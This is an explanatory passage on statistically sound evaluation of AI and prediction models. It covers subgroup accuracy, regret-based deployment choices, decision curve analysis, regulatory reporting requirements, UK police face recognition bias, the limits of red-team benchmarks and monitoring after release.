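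Finding a failure may take less data than measuring it precisely. Suppose the required accuracy is 80% and a group's true accuracy is 70%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 110 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. An evaluator who tests 20 groups and wants no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm needs about 230 items in that group for the same chance of detection. If the group's true accuracy is 75%, even testing that group alone takes about 420 items.

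The ordinary formula for the margin of error is also unreliable for very small groups. If a model gets all ten items right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while a better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range from 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), software for analysing subgroup performance, uses a different type of interval for some measures when a group has 50 cases or fewer.

When a group is too small to show clearly whether a model is accurate enough, someone has to decide what counts as passing. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules. An optimist accepts the model unless the data show that its accuracy is below the required level in at least one group. A pessimist accepts it only if the data show that its accuracy is above that level in every group. Suppose the requirement is 80%, and the model gets 17 of a group's 25 items right. The optimist would accept this 68% score because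 the upper confidence bound is about 83%. If the model got 22 right, the pessimist would still reject its 88% score because the lower bound is about 77%.

The optimist's rule passes any group that the evaluator has barely tested, so it gives a developer little reason to test small groups thoroughly. The pessimist's rule can reject a good model for lack of data, but more testing can correct this. For a system that could seriously harm people, the pessimist's rule is usually the better choice.

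Himmelreich and colleagues also warn against dealing with noise by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. If the limit on this weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else.

### What a report needs to state

A reader needs four pieces of information to interpret a worst-group score or a worst-case curve:

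- **Group sizes.** These should include the number of independent people, documents or projects as well as the number of items.
- **How the evaluator chose the groups.** A group named in advance needs a different analysis from one that a search discovered, and the reader should also know which groups the evaluator merged, left out or had to guess.
- **The correction.** An evaluator who has adjusted for selection or smoothed the scores should name the method and publish the raw scores too.
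- **The kind of interval.** It may cover one group, all the groups or every point on a curve.

In the 20-group example, an evaluator might write: "We named 20 groups in advance and tested 100 independent items in each. The lowest raw score was 72%. After subtracting sampling noise, we found no measurable variation between groups. The simultaneous 95% interval for the lowest-scoring group runs from 60% to 84%, so we can't tell from this test whether the model meets an 80% requirement for that group."

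## Using a range of weightings to decide on deployment

The help desk's manager has to choose a model before knowing how many fraud reports (C) will arrive. Suppose technical faults (B) stay at 20% of queries and fraud reports make up between 5% and 20%. Model 1's lead is 4.4 − 37c points, where c is the share of queries that are fraud reports, so it falls from 2.55 points when that share is 5% to −3.0 when it is 20%. Neither model leads across the whole range, so the manager needs a rule for choosing between them.

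One such rule uses regret, the gap between the chosen model's score and the best score available at the mix that actually occurs. With Model 1, the largest possible regret is 3.0 points, when fraud reaches 20%. With Model 2, it is 2.55 points, when fraud is 5%. A manager who wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore picks Model 2.

Choosing the range implies a judgement about how likely each mix is, even though the rule doesn't explicitly require one. With two models and one changing share, the rule always selects the model that leads at the midpoint of the range, here 12.5%. Someone who thought every share in the range equally likely and wanted the highest expected score would make the same choice. If the manager had set the upper limit at 18%, Model 1's largest regret would have been 2.3 points, and the rule would have selected Model 1.

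Adding a model that the manager would never choose can change which one they pick. Suppose a third candidate scores 97 on billing questions (A), 80 on faults and 30 on fraud. It beats Model 1 by half a point when fraud is at 5%, which raises Model 2's largest regret to 3.05 points. Model 1's largest regret is still 3.0 and the third candidate's is 5.8, so the manager now picks Model 1.

These differences are also small compared with the noise in the test. Model 1's score on fraud reports has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, which can shift its weighted average by about 2 points when fraud has a weight of 20%. A gap of 0.45 points between two models' largest regrets is no reason to reject a cheaper or faster model.

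### What each rule assumes

The table compares this rule with three others. For the last one, we assume each month's fraud share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5% and 20%.

| Rule | Choice | What the manager has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score | Model 1 if fraud will average less than 11.9%, otherwise Model 2 | An average mix |
| At least 75 in every group | Model 2 | A minimum score |
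| Smallest largest regret | Model 2 | A range of mixes and a list of candidates |
| At least 85 in 90% of months | Model 2 | A standard, a share of months and the probability of each mix |

The expected score is the right guide when the company gains or loses in proportion to the number of queries handled correctly. In that case, only the score at the average mix of queries matters. The expected score is misleading when the manager has no real basis for estimating the average mix, or when one very bad month would do more harm than several good ones could repair.

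A minimum standard makes sense when there is a duty to each group, because good results for other groups can't make up for a failure. But it may leave the manager with no model to deploy. If the minimum were 81, Model 2 would also fail because it scored 80 on fraud reports, and the company would have to keep its existing service, which might be worse than either model. A model can also pass by luck. Model 2's score of 80 comes from 100 cases, so its true score on fraud reports could be as low as 72.

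The quantile rule suits a contract with a penalty for each month below standard. Model 1 would reach 85 in about 70% of months and Model 2 in all of them. The rule doesn't account for how far a model falls short. With a standard of 83, both models would pass at every share, and the manager would need another way to choose between them.

Three of the four rules favour Model 2, but that majority doesn't decide the choice. Two favour it because of standards the manager picked, and the third because of where the range ends.

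### Restricting the system

The choice changes if the company can send fraud reports to staff instead of the model. On the original mix, Model 1 averages 91.7 over the remaining queries and Model 2 averages 87.6. Model 1 leads by at least 3.75 points across the range, so the manager no longer needs to predict fraud's share to choose a model.

The restriction has drawbacks that the averages don't reflect. Staff have to answer between 5% and 20% of all queries, and a filter has to identify those queries. When fraud is at 20%, Model 1 still gets more queries right than Model 2 as long as the filter catches more than half of the fraud reports. But if the filter misses a customer's report, the customer gets an answer from a model that is right on only half of such reports, so a company with a minimum standard for fraud has to apply it to the filter and the model together.

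### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers have used ranges like this to make decisions since 2006, when Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis. The method shows whether using a diagnostic test or prediction model would do more good than treating everybody or nobody. The phrase "decision curve analysis" appeared in more than 1,500 abstracts in 2022, according to *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*.

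The curve's horizontal axis is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The vertical axis is

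net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the test detects, specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, and w is the odds at the threshold. In the example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives these net benefits, in cancers found per 100 men after subtracting the harm of unnecessary biopsies:

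| Threshold | Test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 | 0 |

Doctors do better to biopsy everyone if their threshold is below 6.9%, and to use the test if it is higher. A prediction model based on several markers beats all three options except at thresholds below about 2 or 3%, which would be hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. Vickers and colleagues stop the plot at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before doing a biopsy. Since the model is the best option over the whole plausible range, a hospital can adopt it without settling how its doctors and patients weigh the two errors. If another option had been best in part of that range, the usual conclusion would have been that the model's benefit was unproven or limited to people with particular preferences.

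Other evaluations often leave out the comparison with simple defaults, though it is easy to add. Kumar and Saminathan's test of routers included a policy of always choosing the mid-priced model. This policy exactly matched Aurelio, the router with the best overall results, on three of four benchmarks and came within 0.3 percentage points on the fourth. Ranking only the routers would not have shown how little Aurelio's choices added.

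Vickers and colleagues see little need for confidence intervals on decision curves. They argue that if one bus has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is sound advice for someone who must take one of the two buses today, but it is weaker for an evaluator who has picked the best of many models, because that model's lead is probably inflated. It is also weaker for a hospital that would have to pay to replace a system that works. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

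A decision curve varies the importance of errors but holds the mix of patients fixed, so its net benefit may not apply where the mix is different. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, a study of a blood test, warns that the test's net benefit was inflated because sepsis patients made up 33.8% of the sample, compared with 5–15% in real emergency departments. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 23.7 per 100 patients at a prevalence of 33.8%, but only 3.5 at a prevalence of 10%.

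### Averaging over plausible costs and prevalences

Two papers from 2025 turn such ranges into single scores. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, average a classifier's cost over only the thresholds that someone might plausibly use. At threshold c, a false alarm costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. If every threshold from a to b is equally likely, then

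average cost = [mean of (y − s′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] / 2(b − a)

Here y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, and s is the predicted risk. The marks on s′ and y′ mean that any value outside the range moves to the nearest end of it. (The published formula lacks the 2, which makes no difference to rankings.)

Suppose the range is 10% to 30%, and a healthy patient has a predicted risk of 20%. The formula gives (0.04 − 0.01)/0.4, or 0.075. A direct calculation gives the same result. Doctors with thresholds between 10% and 20% would treat the patient unnecessarily, with an average penalty of 0.15. They make up half the range, and half of 0.15 is 0.075.

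Averaging only over the relevant range of weightings can change which model ranks best. US guidelines disagree about when to offer tamoxifen, a drug that helps to prevent breast cancer, with risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. Averaged over all thresholds, that model was the worst, with a Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted risks) of 0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with an average loss about 18% lower. Moderate changes to these limits didn't alter the result. However, the model is specialized for this decision, and a clinic that used its predicted risks for any other purpose could get poor results.

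Evaluators rarely use scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight. Fewer than 15% used a score that averages over thresholds the way a Brier score does.

In the second paper, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) keep the harm assigned to each kind of error fixed and vary the prevalence of the disease. They ask experts for a lower and an upper limit on prevalence. Because prevalence can differ tenfold or more between populations, they spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds between those limits. If the limits are 0.01% and 1%, about half the weight falls below 0.1%. The method assumes that populations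 differ only in the proportion of patients who have the disease, and not in what patients with or without it look like.

At the help desk, which model leads on average depends on whether the weightings are spread evenly over fraud's share or over its log-odds. If the share is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 20%, it averages 12.5%, and Model 2 leads by 0.2 points. If the log-odds are spread evenly between the same limits, the share averages 11.0%, and Model 1 leads by 0.3 points. A report that gives a single score averaged over a range should therefore also show the curve.

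The same paper evaluates predictions of death in intensive care. The predictions had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Their accuracy averaged over a range of death rates was lower for African American patients, because the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for them. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few African American patients to draw conclusions about the full dataset, but the example shows how a hospital could reach opposite conclusions about the same group from two standard measures.

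### What regulators ask for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, when appropriate, how well it performs for the specific people or groups its provider intends it to be used on. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give both the accuracy for those groups and the expected overall accuracy. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

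In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, along with the uncertainty in each result.

Neither text calls for a curve, or for averages under other mixes of patients or users. A buyer can calculate these from a table of group scores if the developer has chosen the right groups and gives their sizes. The phrase "when appropriate" leaves EU providers considerable discretion on both points.

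The EU duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of compliance with them. The American record before the draft guidance was poor. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices and found that 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than they published, but hospitals choosing a device see only what was published.

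Developers of general-purpose AI also leave out basic figures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. Without those two numbers for each category, nobody can reweight the results or put a margin of error on them.

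### Two police systems in Britain

British police forces have changed how they use face recognition because of subgroup results. In August 2024, Essex Police began using live face recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. The force paused its use after a University of Cambridge test found that the system was better at identifying Black men on the watchlist than people in any other group. It had last used the system on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the public learned of the pause from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

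The force received a second test, by the National Physical Laboratory, three months after the first. The laboratory found a difference in the same direction but judged it not statistically significant. Both tests gave results for a range of match thresholds, which set the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force used these results. At thresholds of 55, 60 and 65, the laboratory found no significant differences between groups. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, warned against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against going below 50 without an exceptional need. A threshold of 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, but he thought the change was not necessarily worthwhile, and the force settled on 55.

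Here, reporting over a range helped the force find a setting instead of just accepting or rejecting the system, as supporters of such reports hope. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and two competent tests gave different results for this one. The evidence the force cites doesn't fully justify its confidence that 55 is equitable.

The second case had the opposite outcome. The Police National Database lets forces compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the database's search algorithm, including searches for people who weren't in the reference images. At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04% of those searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was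 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, the algorithm returned no false candidates and still found 91.9% of the people who were in the reference images.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures don't show how many of the lost candidates were the right person. The laboratory's test suggests that few correct matches are lost at a threshold of 0.9, but its photographs were mostly sharp, while police often search with stills from security cameras.

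The system stayed in use. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that trained staff check every candidate by eye, and that the government has bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said that the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before. The subgroup results had led to a restriction that lasted about a month, and the police forces that wanted more leads had decided how to weigh the two kinds of error.

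As with the face-analysis programs, an average could have hidden the problem. If 80% of searches were for white people and 10% for each of the other two groups, the average false candidate rate at 0.8 would be only 1.0%. The weights should also reflect who suffers from an error. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects the person in the database whose face the algorithm wrongly returns, not the unknown person in the photograph.

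### Uses that the test never sampled

Every calculation so far reweights tested cases. Kaur shows that these cases may not reveal how often a model causes harm in use. In a red-team test, evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. If 520 independent prompts produce none, the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But the result puts no limit on the harm rate in use, because all the harm could come from a kind of request that is very rare in the test and very common among users.

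If 20 of the 520 prompts are about medicines and none of those 20 produces a failure, the upper limit for that topic is 13.9%. A pharmacy that uses the model only for such questions therefore has a far weaker assurance than the headline figure implies. If the test had no prompts about medicines, the limit would be 100%. A company whose traffic was 90% like the test and 10% about medicines could then have an overall harm rate of up to about 10.5%. Reweighting can't lower that figure, because the test has no cases about medicines to reweight.

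Kaur compared two popular red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries to measure how much the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Text similarity was about 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.06 between those prompts and the real queries. Some difference is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and most users aren't attackers. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison, so we don't know how well the benchmarks represent attacks.

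Even for the kinds of use that a test samples, how much evidence is needed depends on the decision. In Kaur's rule, L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A clean result justifies release only if it cuts those odds by a factor of at least L × O. Suppose L is 100, the odds are even, and a "safe" model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. The test then needs 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Existing public benchmarks are large enough, or nearly so, for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

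### Monitoring after release

Suppose the help desk's manager expects fraud to stay near 10% and deploys Model 1. That choice is right only while fraud stays below 11.9%, so someone has to keep measuring the fraud rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 11.9%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs to classify about 1,600 queries, which takes about a week and a half at 1,000 queries a week.

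The crossing point can move as well. If Model 1's score on technical faults falls from 80 to 70, its lead shrinks by 2 points at every mix in the range, and Model 2 overtakes it once fraud passes 6.5%. A manager who tracked only the mix would see fraud steady at 10% and keep Model 1, even though Model 2 is now the better choice. The company has to retest each environment from time to time and recalculate the crossing point each time.

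Essex Police says it will review its alerts and their outcomes to check that a threshold of 55 remains fair. Such a review can reveal false alarms, but the differences the two tests found were in how often the system recognised people on the watchlist. When the system fails to recognise someone, there is no alert to review, so the force can measure the recognition rate only by repeating the test with people whose identities it knows.

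### Choosing and reading the range

Ranges are harder to interpret than single scores. Vickers and colleagues recall a respected epidemiologist who claimed to have met at most a couple of people who could explain a decision curve. But a 2019 review by Capogrosso and Vickers found that 92% of studies interpreted their decision curves correctly. Those researchers were reading their own curves, however, and Vickers co-invented the method. Among studies that had corrected their models for overfitting, 61% didn't make clear whether they had also corrected the curve.

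People who have to act on a report often aren't researchers. When the results for the Police National Database came out, Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, on behalf of elected police commissioners, that the language was technical, though they had no trouble finding the bias it described. One way to help such readers is a tool that lets them set their own weights, though the LMArena interviews didn't show that this improves their choices. Another is to state the crossing point in a sentence, as the help desk's evaluator could.

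Developers can also choose a range that favors their model. Model 1's developer could publish results for fraud shares of 5% to 10%, where it always leads, while Model 2's could publish 15% to 20%, and both charts would be accurate. Developers could likewise choose the required accuracy that makes the certificate α\* look best, since α\* can depend heavily on it.

The best protection is for the buyer, or someone else with no stake in the result, to fix the range before seeing any scores. Vickers and colleagues insist on this order for decision curves, and criticize studies that find the thresholds at which a model does well and then recommend those thresholds to patients. The rest of the curve can still be shown. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95%, but limits its conclusions to a range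 fixed in advance, 5% to 30%. Its model beat both defaults over most of that range, and because the limits were already fixed, the study could not move them to claim that the model did so throughout.
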